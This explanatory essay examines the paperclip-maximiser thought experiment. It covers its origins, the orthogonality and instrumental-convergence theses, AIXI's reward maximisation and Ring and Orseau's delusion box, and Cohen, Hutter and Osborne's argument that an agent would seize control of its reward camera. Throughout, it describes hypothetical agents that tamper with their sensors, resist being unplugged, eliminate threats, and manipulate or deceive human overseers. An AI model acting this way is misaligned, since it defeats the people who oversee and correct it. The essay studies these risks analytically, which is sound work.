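# Is a paperclip maximiser a real danger? Goals about the world and agents that only sense it

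## The thought experiment and the claims it rests on

A paperclip maximiser is an imagined artificial intelligence whose only goal is that there be as many paperclips as possible. It is far more capable than any human, and it turns everything it can reach, including people, into paperclips or machines for making them. Since 2003 philosophers and AI researchers have used the example to argue that a very intelligent machine need not value anything that people value, and that it could do enormous harm while pursuing a goal that looks harmless. The example uses paperclips because nobody has strong feelings about them. *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")*, an AI Alignment Forum wiki entry by Multicore, Swimmer963 and Raemon, contrasts making them with curing cancer or winning wars, and adds that nobody is likely to build a paperclip maximiser.

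People disagree about whether the example describes a real danger. Some critics doubt that anyone could make a machine care about paperclips, since a machine receives only data from its sensors. Others doubt that a machine has to care about the physical world to solve problems well.

### Bostrom's version of 2003

Most writers cite the version in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a short conference paper by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003), who described the paper as a cartoonish sketch. It is about superintelligence, which he defines as an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field.

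Bostrom mentions paperclips twice. The first mention is in a list of ways superintelligence would differ from other technologies, one of which is that its motives need not resemble ours. It might want only to serve humanity, or it might equally have a single arbitrary goal, such as making as many paperclips as possible, and resist with all its might any attempt to change that goal. He returns to paperclips when he discusses what could go wrong. A well-meaning team of programmers might "make a big mistake in designing its goal system" and end up with a superintelligence whose top goal is paperclips. It would then start to turn the whole earth, and then more and more of space, into paperclip factories.

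Bostrom needs two further claims to get from a silly goal to the loss of the planet. One is that the first superintelligence might have no rival, and could kill other agents, persuade them or block their attempts to interfere. The other is that an agent has no reason to change its top goal from X to Y if it expects the change to make X less likely. Bostrom saw this second claim as good news, because it implied that a superintelligence that starts out friendly will stay friendly, and he ended by recommending that people build one with great care and as soon as possible. He limited the argument to machines with a definite, clearly identified top goal, which he thought human beings might not have.

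The factory setting and the request for paperclips appear in neither passage and came later. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom describes an AI that manages production in a factory and has the final goal of making as many paperclips as it can. In a 2014 Salon interview, *Our weird robot apocalypse*, he spoke of people giving an AI an explicit goal, which he said could be anything. *The Misfit Prodigy*, a 2025 book chapter about him, combines these versions. It describes an AI with the task of improving a paperclip factory's output, then quotes the 2003 paper for what follows.

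### Who had it first

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI, believes he came up with the example. "As far as I know, it's me," he said in MIRI's podcast transcript *Sam Harris and Eliezer Yudkowsky on “AI: Racing Toward the Brink”* (2018), but he added that it could still be Bostrom.

The earliest known mention is Yudkowsky's. On 11 March 2003 he wrote to the Extropians mailing list, a forum for enthusiasts of future technology, about hostile AIs with no qualities except computational intelligence devoted to making endless paperclips. He used the example without introducing it. Bostrom presented his paper at a conference in Baden-Baden that opened on 28 July, and it was on his website by 5 August. But authors usually submit conference papers months ahead, so Bostrom may have written the paperclip passages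 before March. His paper cites Yudkowsky on two other matters but credits nobody for the paperclip example.

Yudkowsky remembers a still earlier message, and in February 2023 he offered $200 to anyone who could find it. No public record shows that anyone did. Going by the known dates, he was the first to mention the idea in public, by nearly five months, but the dates don't show who thought of it first. The two men knew each other's work and could have arrived at the idea separately or in a conversation that neither wrote down.

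### Two readings

It matters who came up with the example first because the two men meant different things by it. On the better-known reading, people give the AI a paperclip goal and it obeys too well. The fault is in the instruction, which left out everything else that people care about. AI researchers call this a failure of outer alignment, meaning that the designers specify the wrong goal.

Yudkowsky rejects that reading. According to MIRI's transcript, he was worried about an AI that ends up with "a randomly rolled utility function" whose maximum is a tiny molecular shape resembling a paperclip. He thought Google's engineers were too sensible to order an AI to make paperclips. He worried instead that engineers do not know how to give an AI a particular goal and keep it there, so training on a sensible objective could leave the system with a worthless one that nobody chose. Researchers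 call that a failure of inner alignment. The shapes are tiny because, if the utility function awards a point for each object, the AI scores highest by making every object as small as it can be and still count.

In October 2022 Yudkowsky repeated the correction on Twitter, calling the story of the obedient machine a misunderstanding and its lesson false. The Alignment Forum's wiki has since renamed its entry after "squiggles" to avoid the association with a factory. When pressed for odds in another online discussion, Yudkowsky guessed that about one in four uncontrolled superintelligences would spend most of their resources on such squiggles. He said he had never considered the question before that day and might be off by a factor of ten or a hundred.

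Bostrom's 2003 text fits neither reading exactly. His programmers are at fault because they make a mistake in designing the goal system, but they mean well, and he never says that they wanted paperclips. The difference between the readings matters because the first requires engineers to be able to put a chosen goal into a machine, which the second rules out.

### A machine, a tray and a camera

A small example helps show what a goal about paperclips would involve. A machine has a wire press, an empty tray and a camera above the tray. At each time step the machine takes an action, the world changes, and the machine receives an observation, the data its sensors deliver at that step. The world state is how things are outside the machine, whether or not the machine observes them. In this example, it is the number of paperclips in the tray. The machine receives only the camera's picture of the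 tray, never the world state itself.

From its past actions and observations the machine has learned a world model, an account of what produces its observations and how its actions change them. It also has a utility function, a rule that gives each possible outcome a number, which the machine tries to make as high as it can expect. Since it cannot be sure what an action will lead to, it multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by the probability of that outcome and adds up the results:

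EU(a) = Σ P(s | h, a) × U(s)

Here a is an action, h is the history of actions and observations so far, and s runs over the possible outcomes. The world model supplies the probabilities P, and the utility function supplies U. The sum is the action's expected utility, and the machine picks the action with the highest expected utility.

Suppose the press makes ten paperclips nine times out of ten and otherwise jams and makes none. Suppose too that the machine can reach a photograph of a tray with a hundred paperclips in it and hang it in front of the lens. If U counts the paperclips in the tray, running the press has an expected utility of 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9, and hanging the photograph has an expected utility of 0. If U counts the paperclips in the camera's picture, running the press still has an expected utility of 9, but hanging the photograph has an expected utility of 100.

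| Action | Expected utility if U counts paperclips in the tray | Expected utility if U counts paperclips in the picture |
|---|---|---|
| Run the press | 9 | 9 |
| Hang the photograph | 0 | 100 |

The first machine makes paperclips and the second hangs up the photograph. Both have the same world model and reason equally well. The second machine correctly predicts that the tray will stay empty, but its utility function has no term for the tray. The first machine has a world-directed goal, which means that a state of the world satisfies it and that certain observations alone are not enough.

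Both kinds of utility function appear in the literature. Yudkowsky uses the first kind in *Paperclip maximizer*. His maximiser's utility rises in proportion to the number of paperclips times the number of seconds each one lasts, over the lifetime of the universe, so ten paperclips that last a minute count for as much as a hundred that last six seconds. The definition doesn't mention sensors. The agent doesn't have to calculate perfectly, as long as it always prefers the action it expects to lead to more paperclips. *Convergence of Expected Utility For Universal AI* (2009) uses the second kind. Its utility function takes a complete sequence of perceptions as input, so the state of the world affects the score only through what the agent will perceive.

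The formula also separates the model from the utility function, which real designs may not do. In *Re: Ethics was In defense of physics*, an exchange on the SL4 mailing list, one participant defended the idea of a mind that only wants paperclips. He or she suspected the other of thinking of an algorithm "such as reinforcement on neural nets" that does not cleanly separate the model from the utility function. Reinforcement on neural nets adjusts a network's internal numbers so that well-rewarded behaviour becomes more frequent, and it is now an ordinary way to train AI. An engineer who wanted to rewrite U in such a network might not find it in any one place.

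### Intelligence without good sense

The orthogonality thesis is the standard answer to a common first objection to the paperclip maximiser, that anything so clever would see how pointless paperclips are. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) states that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and reasoning from ends to means. He allows a few exceptions. A very simple system could not hold a very complicated goal, and a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

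Yudkowsky argues for the thesis by supposing that a powerful stranger offered humanity a million dollars' worth of resources for every paperclip. People would work out how to make a great many, and they would also grow food and do research along the way. In doing so, they would be answering two factual questions: how many paperclips a given plan would produce, and which plan would produce a very large number. Yudkowsky says that a system that keeps working out the answers to those questions and acts on them is a paperclip maximiser, and that it doesn't need to judge whether paperclips are worth having. He does not extend this to every mind, and grants that human beings might change their values as they became smarter.

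The orthogonality thesis is a weaker claim than people sometimes take it to be. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an article on a reference site about AI alignment, presents it as the claim that at least one possible agent design pursues paperclips. The article does not address what anyone will want to build, and it grants that some designs cannot hold some goals. Its example is AIXI-tl, a version of Marcus Hutter's mathematical ideal of a reward-maximising agent, AIXI, which can care only about direct functions of its sensory data. Bostrom adds in a footnote that a combination of goal and intelligence can be logically possible without being easy to produce in practice. Yudkowsky's first question, about how many paperclips would follow, is about the tray. His argument shows that a machine could answer that question, but not how to build one that acts on the answer and ignores the answer about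 the picture.

The other half of the theory explains why a pointless goal should be bad for bystanders. Instrumental convergence is the claim that very different final goals lead to the same subgoals, because some things are useful for almost any purpose. Bostrom names five:

- staying in existence
- keeping one's present goals
- becoming more intelligent
- improving one's technology
- acquiring resources

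A paperclip maximiser could harm people without malice, because they are made of atoms it could use and they might switch it off. Even a modest goal may not prevent this. Bostrom imagines an agent whose goal is to make just 32 paperclips. After making them, it keeps gathering resources to recount them repeatedly, because each check makes it slightly more certain of success and sacrifices nothing that matters to its goal.

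He adds conditions here too. Expansion may not be worth the effort for an agent that lacks easy ways to gather resources or has rivals as strong as itself. His description of unlimited growth applies to an agent that faces no serious opposition.

### Four claims

Others have broken the argument into steps before. In an exchange that Econlib (2016) published, Yudkowsky numbered his premises, beginning with orthogonality and instrumental convergence, and the economist Bryan Caplan answered them in turn. Caplan agreed that AIs are not automatically nice and found the rest of the first premise too full of jargon to judge. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence": The Central Argument*, a map of the reasoning in Bostrom's book, lists both theses and a premise about power, that a superintelligence would have the means to bring any resources on earth under its control. The trouble over trays and pictures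 calls for a different division:

1. An agent can have a world-directed goal.
2. Powerful AI will tend to have one.
3. Pursuing such a goal without limit is catastrophic.
4. The AI systems people build resemble such an agent.

If claim 1 is false, so are claims 2 and 4. Claim 3 could be true even if nobody ever builds a maximiser, just as a poison can be deadly even if nobody drinks it. Claim 2 could be false and claim 4 true if powerful AI had no natural tendency towards such goals, but companies deliberately built agents with those goals because they found such agents useful.

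If the orthogonality thesis holds for goals about the world, claim 1 follows. The instrumental convergence thesis is an argument for claim 3. Neither thesis gives any reason to believe claim 2 or claim 4, and anyone who treats the paperclip maximiser as a forecast needs at least one of those.

### Two objections

The objection from sensory data challenges claim 1, or at least anyone's ability to make it true on purpose. Everything an agent learns about paperclips reaches it through its sensors, and so does any feedback from its makers. If the press runs a thousand times with no photograph in reach, the machine that counts paperclips in the tray and the machine that counts them in the picture will behave identically and earn identical praise. Trainers who have only such runs to go on cannot know which machine they have made. If they have made the second, it will turn to the photograph as soon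 as it can, which researchers call wireheading. Some critics conclude that nobody knows how to make any AI care about the actual number of paperclips rather than some pattern in its input.

How much this difficulty weakens the thought experiment depends on the version. It directly undermines the story of the obedient factory AI, because in that story people choose paperclips and have to get that goal into the machine. If they can't, the AI in the story never exists, and whatever they build instead raises other questions. Yudkowsky's version starts from that difficulty. Nate Soares, his colleague at MIRI, made the strong claim on Sam Harris's podcast, Making Sense, that no one is anywhere near able to point these systems at a target in a way that would survive their growth into superintelligence. But this version still needs the accidental goal to be about molecules. The premise that engineers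 cannot control what a system ends up wanting does not imply that the system will want something in the physical world. It might want a pattern in its own input, or have nothing that deserves to be called a goal.

The second objection denies only claim 2. A system can be a cross-domain optimiser, meaning that it finds good solutions to many kinds of problem, without wanting anything from physical reality. Given a chess position, it returns a strong move, and given a conjecture, it returns a proof. In each case it searches for an output that meets a formal test, and then it stops. K. Eric Drexler, in a 2019 report for the Future of Humanity Institute, the Oxford centre that Bostrom directed, argues similarly that a system of AI services is not equivalent to a utility-maximising agent. Multicore and colleagues take the opposite view of purely mathematical goals, saying that an AI that wanted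 to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, might convert all available matter into computer processors. The idea goes back to the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky. An AI-assisted proof of the hypothesis arrived in November 2026, and no machine took over the earth's computers to produce it. That is some evidence for the objection, but Minsky was imagining an agent that wants the proof whatever the consequences, not a program that searches for a proof and then stops.

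## Theory of an agent rewarded through its senses

In February 2011 Anders Sandberg, a colleague of Bostrom's at the Future of Humanity Institute, published a blog essay called "Why we should fear the Paperclipper". His example of a machine that might set out to make paperclips was AIXI, Marcus Hutter's ideal reward maximiser. Readers discussing the essay online objected that AIXI was the wrong example. AIXI tries to get a high reward, and the reward is a number that arrives along a wire. A clever enough AIXI would disconnect the wire from the 3D printer, attach a tiny device that always reported success, and make no paperclips.

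Theorists have mostly agreed that AIXI would go for the wire. They disagree about whether it would then be safe to have around.

### How AIXI chooses

AIXI and its environment take turns. In each cycle AIXI takes an action and the environment sends back an input. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, splits that input into a regular observation, such as a camera image, and a reward, which is a number. AIXI's task is to make the sum of its rewards as large as it can. It starts out knowing nothing about its environment except that some computer program could produce it, and it chooses each action as follows:

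1. It takes every possible program as a hypothesis about the environment. A program reads AIXI's actions and prints out the inputs that AIXI would receive.
2. It gives each program a weight of 2^(−ℓ), where ℓ is the program's length in bits. A program of 10 bits weighs 1/1,024 and one of 13 bits weighs 1/8,192, so simpler hypotheses count for more.
3. It discards every program that would have printed something different from the inputs it has received so far.
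4. For each action it could take now, it works out the future rewards that the surviving programs predict, assuming that it also chooses as well as possible in every later cycle. It averages these totals by the programs' weights.
5. It takes the action with the highest average, receives the next input, and starts again.

Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, writes all of this in one line. Slightly shortened, it reads:

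aₖ = arg max Σ … max Σ [rₖ + … + rₘ] × Σ 2^(−ℓ(q))

Here aₖ is the action in cycle k, rₖ is the reward in that cycle, and m is AIXI's last cycle. The rightmost sum adds up the weights of all programs q that fit both AIXI's past and the future it is considering. The other sums average over possible inputs, and the maxima that alternate with them pick the best action after each input.

Suppose only two programs have survived, one of 100 bits and one of 103. The shorter one has 2³ = 8 times the weight, so AIXI gives it a probability of 8/9 and the longer one 1/9. If the two programs predict different inputs for the next cycle, the actual input will eliminate at least one of them, and AIXI learns only through such eliminations.

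*From AGI to ASI* (2026) restates the sense in which AIXI is optimal. No other agent has a higher expected reward averaged over all computable environments, with simpler ones counting for more. Another agent may still do better in a particular environment. No computer can run AIXI, but researchers have built approximations of it. Hutter reports that one of them learned noughts and crosses, Pacman and a simplified form of poker by trial and error, without being told the rules.

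### The reward is part of the input

Nothing in the formula refers to paperclips. A surviving program may simulate a tray and every paperclip in it, but AIXI uses only the inputs the program prints and adds up the rewards in them. If two plans lead to the same rewards, AIXI is indifferent between them, even if one fills the tray and the other leaves it empty.

A participant in another online discussion illustrated this with a robot whose input is a frame from a video camera and whose reward is large when the frame shows a happy puppy and small otherwise. In the laboratory, the robot can either follow a puppy around or not. It follows the puppy, so anyone watching would call it a puppy-following robot. Then somebody gives it a printer and sticky tape. The robot prints a picture of a happy puppy and tapes it to the camera, because the picture will stay in view even if the real puppy leaves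 the room.

AIXI's mathematics contains no action called "change the input wires", as another participant objected, but AIXI doesn't need one to tamper with its inputs. Its actions are bare outputs, such as movements of a limb, and its programs predict what inputs will follow. If some sequence of movements ends with a photograph over the lens, an accurate program predicts a run of high rewards after those movements, and AIXI treats them like any other good plan, without needing a concept of cheating.

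*AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration of agents of this family, includes a small grid world with the same temptation. One tile lets the agent alter its own sensors so that every later input carries the largest reward the programming language can safely represent, about 10^16. The agent earns far less on any route that leaves its sensors unaltered. The researchers built the demonstration to illustrate the theory, so it is weak evidence about systems not designed for that purpose.

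### The delusion box

Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau gave the problem a general form in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011). They split the environment into an ordinary inner part and a delusion box, a device between the inner part and the agent. Observations from the inner part pass through the box, which can change them before they reach the agent. At each step the agent supplies the program that the box runs. At first the box passes everything through unchanged, but the agent can make it output anything. The photograph, the tape and the swapped wire are all special cases.

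They then asked how four kinds of agent would behave. All four plan as AIXI does and differ only in what earns them utility and how they weigh the future.

| Agent | What earns it utility | What it does with the box |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | The reward number in its input | Sets the reward to its maximum at every step |
| Goal-seeking | Observations that meet a set test, the sooner the better | Writes itself the shortest series of observations that meets the test |
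| Prediction-seeking | Correct predictions of its next observation | Feeds itself a sequence that is easy to predict |
| Knowledge-seeking | Ruling out hypotheses about its environment | Leaves the box alone most of the time |

AIXI is a reinforcement-learning agent. The goal-seeking agent matters just as much for the paperclip maximiser, because an obvious way to repair AIXI is to replace its reward with a goal. Ring and Orseau show that this repair fails if the goal is a test on the agent's observations. An agent that must see a hundred paperclips in the tray can use the delusion box to make itself see them.

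The knowledge-seeking agent behaves differently because output it controls from the box rules out no hypothesis about the world beyond the box, so it prefers to observe that world directly. Ring and Orseau conclude that such an agent may be the best design for a general artificial intelligence. But the agent seeks knowledge, and a designer who wanted paperclips or cured patients would have no obvious way to make it produce them. In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2012) similarly criticises the agent for being specialised, and proposes computing utility from the agent's learned model of the world instead.

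### When the box pays

The reward-driven agent's choice depends on one inequality. Let P be the agent's probability that a delusion box exists, and let r be the average reward per step that it would earn without using one. Rewards lie between 0 and 1.

If the agent tries to use the box and the box exists, it gets a reward of 1. If there is no box, the worst it can get is 0. So trying the box is worth at least P. If the agent works honestly, it earns r on average in a world with a box, and in a world without one it can't earn more than 1. So honest work is worth at most rP + (1 − P). The box is certain to be the better choice once

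P > rP + (1 − P), which is the same as P > 1/(2 − r).

If honest work yields an average reward of 0.6, the threshold is 1/1.4, or about 0.71. An agent that is 80 per cent sure of the box can expect at least 0.8 from using it and at most 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.2 = 0.68 from honest work. The threshold falls to 0.5 if honest work yields nothing and rises to 0.91 if it yields 0.9. A higher reward for honest work therefore delays the switch, but only an honest reward of 1 at every step would prevent it.

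The bound also favours honest work, because it assumes that an agent in a world without a box might earn a perfect reward. If honest work earns 0.6 whether or not the box exists, and a failed attempt to use the box earns nothing, then trying the box has the higher expected reward once P exceeds 0.6.

The goal-seeking agent will use the box at a much lower P, because its utility halves with every step of delay. If reaching the goal honestly would take ten steps and faking it would take three, then by Ring and Orseau's formula the agent will use the box once P exceeds 2^(3 − 10), which is 1/128.

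All of this depends on the agent coming to believe in the box. Ring and Orseau assume that the agent has explored enough to make P high enough for the argument, and Hibbard adds that exploration can bring P arbitrarily close to 1. An agent that never found the box, or stopped exploring early, would keep working. Hibbard also points out that the arguments look formal but are not complete proofs, and Ring and Orseau themselves call them "statements" and "arguments" rather than theorems and proofs. This matters little for the reward case, since anyone can check the inequality, but Ring and Orseau's claims about what the agents do once they can die rest on special cases and some intuition.

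### Whether a wireheading agent is harmless

The objection to Sandberg's essay sounds reassuring, because a machine that has wired itself to maximum reward makes no paperclips and needs no factories. One participant in the discussion compared such a machine to a heroin addict, who may turn to crime but may also be too drowsy to hurt anybody, and thought it quite possible that a machine would lose all motivation once it had adjusted itself. The origin of the word "wireheading" suggests a similar comparison. Hibbard explains that it comes from experiments in the 1950s in which rats neglected to eat so that they could keep activating a wire to the pleasure centres of their brains.

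Unlike the rats, which stopped looking after themselves, a reward maximiser would have reason to keep itself alive. Hutter thought in 2012 that AIXI would probably refuse to hack its own reward system, because doing so would lead to death and so to little reward in the long run, though he referred readers to Ring and Orseau's paper on the point. His argument assumes that the hack is fatal. If the agent could hack its reward and survive, maximising long-run reward would give it reason to do both.

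Ring and Orseau reach that conclusion in the second half of their paper, where they let the environment read and rewrite the agent's program. In the case they work out, the program can only be the original, which always sets the delusion box to give a reward of 1, or a simpleton, which always sets it to give 0. The agent therefore gets full reward exactly when its program is intact, so it has the same utility function as an agent whose only task is to survive. If the two agents also weigh the future in the same way, they behave identically. Ring and Orseau expect something similar outside this special case, at least under reasonable conditions, but they do not prove it.

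Ring and Orseau also note that, unlike a drugged human being, this agent has to falsify only the reward part of its input, so it can still see the world accurately and reason as well as before. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to replace what they see, which blinds them. A blind agent would want to be safe before it switched on the box, and Ring and Orseau suggest that it might hide, negotiate or eliminate threats to achieve this.

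An agent that already gets its maximum reward might still do a lot to avoid being unplugged. Suppose it has a million cycles left and gets a reward of 1 in each. A one per cent chance that somebody is about to unplug it lowers its expected reward by 10,000. It would therefore gain by removing that risk if doing so took fewer than 10,000 cycles without reward, and afterwards it would go back to doing nothing. A participant in the puppy discussion illustrated this with a story in which AIXI learns that an asteroid will destroy its computer, takes over some factories, launches a rocket to push the asteroid off course, and returns to its maximum reward. The participant then asked readers to imagine that the threat was instead a person on the way to unplug it.

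Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021), in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, apply this reasoning to AIXI. One of AIXI's hypotheses is that its reward depends on which key somebody presses on a certain computer. If that is how its reward works, the hypothesis will probably come to dominate AIXI's beliefs. If some plan would then let AIXI take over the world, control the key and give itself the maximum reward, AIXI will find it and carry it out. Hutter, one of the three, invented AIXI and had earlier guessed that it would stay off the drug.

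The participants in the puppy discussion argued over a gap in this reasoning. AIXI's formula always gives it m cycles, and none of them is a cycle in which AIXI has ceased to exist, because the calculation happens outside the environment and nothing in the environment can reach it. A strict AIXI could wrongly expect to keep receiving inputs after somebody had smashed its computer. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes a related fault. AIXI considers only environments that meet a certain standard of computability, and AIXI itself fails that standard, so its hypotheses don't include the truth about a world that contains a second AIXI. Ring and Orseau get their survival result by putting the agent's program inside the world. An AIXI-driven robot might still learn a good deal of caution without that change. In Hutter's example, part of the robot's reward depends on its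 battery charge, and it would learn early that some events lower the reward.

Even if an agent wants only its reward, we cannot conclude that it would leave people alone unless it has no way of losing that reward or cannot foresee losing it. The mathematics does not show that every wireheading agent would be dangerous.

### A numbered box and a camera

The fullest argument that such an agent would be fatal is "Advanced artificial agents intervene in the provision of reward", a 2022 paper in *AI Magazine* by Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne. They begin by assuming away the problem of deciding what is good, imagining a magic box that displays how good the world is as a number between 0 and 1. A camera points at the box, a program reads the number in the image, and an agent receives that number as its reward.

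In Hear This Idea's interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, the host asks why anyone would use a numerical reward when they could tell the machine to make the world better. Cohen replies that the agent then has its actions, its observations and a string of text, and that there is no clear way to turn these into a program that selects actions as the text directs. Agents built on language models now routinely follow such instructions, so programmers can do more than his reply suggests. But a machine can follow instructions because doing so has brought it reward, and Cohen's argument is about what such a machine would do if it found a better source of reward.

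The article in The Conversation that summarises the paper explains the argument in steps. Every reward the agent has received matched both the number on the box and the number the camera saw, so its experience gives it no reason to prefer one hypothesis about what determines the reward to the other. The agent should improve the world if the reward follows the box, but control the camera if the reward follows the camera. It can find out which is true by putting a piece of paper with a different number on it in front of the lens. It then gets the reward written on the paper, which disproves the hypothesis about the box. From then on it tries to make sure that the camera sees a 1.

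The experiment is worth doing even for an agent that strongly suspects its reward follows the box. Suppose the 100-bit program from before predicts that the reward follows the box, and the 103-bit program predicts that it follows the camera. The agent gets a reward of 0.6 per cycle from honest work, so if it has 100 cycles left and never experiments, it can expect 60. If it experiments, there is an 8/9 chance that it gets nothing for one cycle and 59.4 from the others, and a 1/9 chance that it gets 100, which averages about 63.9. With these numbers, experimenting raises the expected reward whenever the agent has more than 12 cycles left. An agent with a long future will therefore try the paper even if it only slightly suspects that the reward follows the camera.

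The last step in the argument is that protecting the camera would lead to catastrophe. However safe the camera is, a little more energy could always make it safer from asteroids, cosmic rays or people who interfere. The agent would therefore want all the usable energy on Earth for a fortress around its camera, leaving none for anyone to live on. This agent resembles the one in Bostrom's example that keeps recounting its 32 paperclips.

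The conclusion depends on several assumptions, which The Conversation gives in prose:

- The agent thinks of both hypotheses and has no strong built-in conviction that the reward follows the box.
- It plans rationally, and so runs a test that might pay well and risks little.
- It has some means of interfering with its own feedback.
- It is possible for an agent to gain enough power to secure that feedback, and a sufficiently advanced agent would beat human beings in a contest for it.

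The first three lead to the conclusion that the agent puts the paper over the lens, which is hard to reject if the agent does calculate expected reward. The fourth is needed to conclude that the machine kills everybody rather than just fooling itself, and the example with the box gives no independent reason to believe it. The energy argument also requires the agent to value reward in the distant future almost as much as reward now, since guarding a camera against cosmic rays brings no reward today.

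The usual reply to arguments of this kind is that trained systems don't maximise reward at all. *Reward is not the optimization target*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, argues this for systems trained with model-free policy gradients, a family of methods that includes the widely used algorithm PPO. These methods use reward to adjust a network so that actions followed by high reward become more frequent. The trained network need not predict its reward or plan to increase it. AIXI, by contrast, computes expected reward before every action. Anyone who applies a result about AIXI to a system trained with PPO therefore has to show that the system plans for reward.

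The reply does not mean that PPO prevents wireheading. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026) reports experiments in which agents trained with PPO had a signal that rose when their simulated needs were met, and which they could also raise directly. The researchers capped the total gain from doing this, so that solving the task was the better policy at every setting they checked. In both tasks, the agents still relieved their needs and left the task unsolved. An ideal maximiser would not have done this, because it meant giving up reward. A learner of this kind repeats what has worked, so it can pick up tampering as a habit if tampering is easy during training, which is quite different from planning to guard a camera for ever.

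Cohen and Hutter have narrowed the argument themselves. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, they argue that advanced systems that learn by imitation would probably not cause human extinction. In a paper with Vellambi, they design a reward maximiser that has no use for power. An operator sits with the computer in a sealed room, and the episode ends when the operator leaves. The agent tries only to maximise its reward for the current episode, and it has already received all of that by the time the door opens, so nothing it could do to the outside world would help. They prove that the agent comes to earn at least as much reward as a human mentor, whom it consults less and less often. Given an assumption that they tested only by experiment, they also prove that it eventually learns that outside events don't affect its reward. Like AIXI, this agent could not actually be run,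 and the design doesn't stop it from deceiving or flattering the operator inside the room.

These exceptions leave agents that learn from reward and plan far ahead in the wider world. Cohen and several co-authors wrote about such agents again in *Science* in 2024. According to *Existential risks from AI?* (2024), a blog post about the article, they argued for a ban on certain uses of AI and were most worried about a reward-trained agent capable enough to take control of its rewards.

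### Forbidding the agent to tamper

One participant in the discussion of Sandberg's essay proposed a simpler solution, which was to let the machine maximise its reward but forbid it to interfere with the link between the world and its input. It could build any tools it liked, but it could not distort its own input, for example by wearing rose-coloured glasses. The participant suggested that a separate part of the machine be responsible for the rule and bargain with the part that sought the reward. Others replied that a clever agent would treat the rule as another obstacle. If it were forbidden to put on the glasses, it would build another machine to put them on for it. If the designers made the glasses painful, it would set up a screen that showed what it would like to see.

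To close these gaps, a designer has to define interference, which is harder than it looks. In the example of the machine with the wire press and the camera above the tray, hanging a photograph in front of the lens changes the link between tray and picture. So do changes a designer would welcome, such as wiping dust off the lens, switching on a lamp or fitting a better camera. Unlike the photograph, these changes make the picture a better guide to the tray. But a rule that permits only changes of this kind is a rule about the tray, and a machine that could follow it would already have the kind of goal that AIXI lacks.

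The line between earning reward and tampering with it is even less clear when the judge is human. Hutter lists manipulating or threatening the teacher among the things AIXI might do for a higher reward. If a person watches the tray and presses a button, an honest report, a flattering remark and a threat can all influence the decision to press. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) counts tampering with human feedback as a way of corrupting the reward, alongside direct changes to the program that computes it. One of its examples is a Super Mario game with a bug that lets a player run any code by making the right sequence of moves, each of them ordinary within the game.

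Definitions don't settle the matter either, because the same act can fit more than one. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) distinguishes exploiting a badly chosen reward from interfering with how the reward is measured, and treats the latter as wireheading, a special case of reward hacking. The distinction matters in practice because a better-chosen reward might fix the first problem but wouldn't help with an agent that controls the measurement. But *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023) gives an example that fits both descriptions. An AI guarding a diamond earns a point if the diamond is in the vault. It lets the diamond go and makes the cameras show it in place. The AI tampered with the measurement if the designers specified a reward for a diamond in the vault, but it did what they asked if they specified a reward for the appearance of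 one.

Where designers can identify the tampering action in advance, a small penalty may be enough to deter it. In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, a modest penalty on the action that reset the agents' needs brought them back to the task. The researchers had built that action themselves, so they knew what to penalise. An agent in the real world has more ways to tamper with its own inputs than anyone could list.

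In *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, Tom Everitt and Hutter (2016) looked for a rule that would need no list. Their agent treats its reward as evidence about an unknown true utility function, which it tries to maximise. They show that, without a further constraint, this agent ranks its actions exactly as a plain reward maximiser would, because it counts a faked reward as evidence that the world is going well. So they have the agent estimate two things for each state an action might lead to: how likely it is to observe each reward there, and how likely each reward would be if it came from the true utility function. The agent may take only actions for which the two estimates agree.

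Suppose an agent plays chess for a reward of 1, 0 or −1 and doesn't yet know which positions count as wins. If it rigs its sensor to report 1, it is certain to observe a reward of 1, but its other beliefs imply only a one in three chance that the resulting position deserves that reward. The constraint requires these two probabilities to match, so it rules the action out, even though nobody told the agent what a sensor is or that rigging one is wrong. Everitt and Hutter prove that under the constraint the observed reward drops out of the agent's calculation, leaving the expected utility of the state of the world. In everyday terms, seeing milk in the fridge should make someone more confident that it is there, but deciding to look shouldn't. Deciding to look while holding up a picture of milk breaks this rule, because the person is already certain to see milk, whether or not there is any in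 the fridge.

The proof covers a simplified case in which the agent acts once and receives one reward. It also requires the two sets of beliefs to agree wherever the sensors are working properly, since otherwise the constraint would block legitimate actions or allow cheating. The designer no longer has to list every way of cheating, but must give the agent initial beliefs about what might be valuable, and those beliefs must meet this requirement. Everitt and Hutter leave open how to do that reliably.

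## Theory of a goal defined over a learned model of the world

The agents that used the delusion box, which let them fake their own observations, all had utility functions that took those observations as input. Hibbard proposed an agent that learns a model of the world from experience and computes its utility from the state of the modelled world instead.

He got the idea from thinking about his dogs. They were out of sight as he wrote, but he was confident that they were in the kitchen and, since he couldn't hear them, that they were resting. He also judged them reasonably happy. He based these beliefs on a model of his home built from earlier observations, and because he cares about the dogs, he would avoid anything that spoiled the model. He could still watch a film, because he knows films are make-believe and doesn't use them to update his beliefs about the real world.

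### Utility computed from the model

Hibbard's agent looks for the one program that best explains its history, h, which is the list of its actions and observations so far. A program scores higher the more probable it makes the actual observations, and every extra bit of length halves its score. For example, a program that predicts a 1 with probability 0.8 and a 0 with probability 0.2 at every step gives the observations 1, 0, 1 a probability of 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.128. The agent uses the highest-scoring program, q₀, as its world model, whereas AIXI keeps every program that fits the history.

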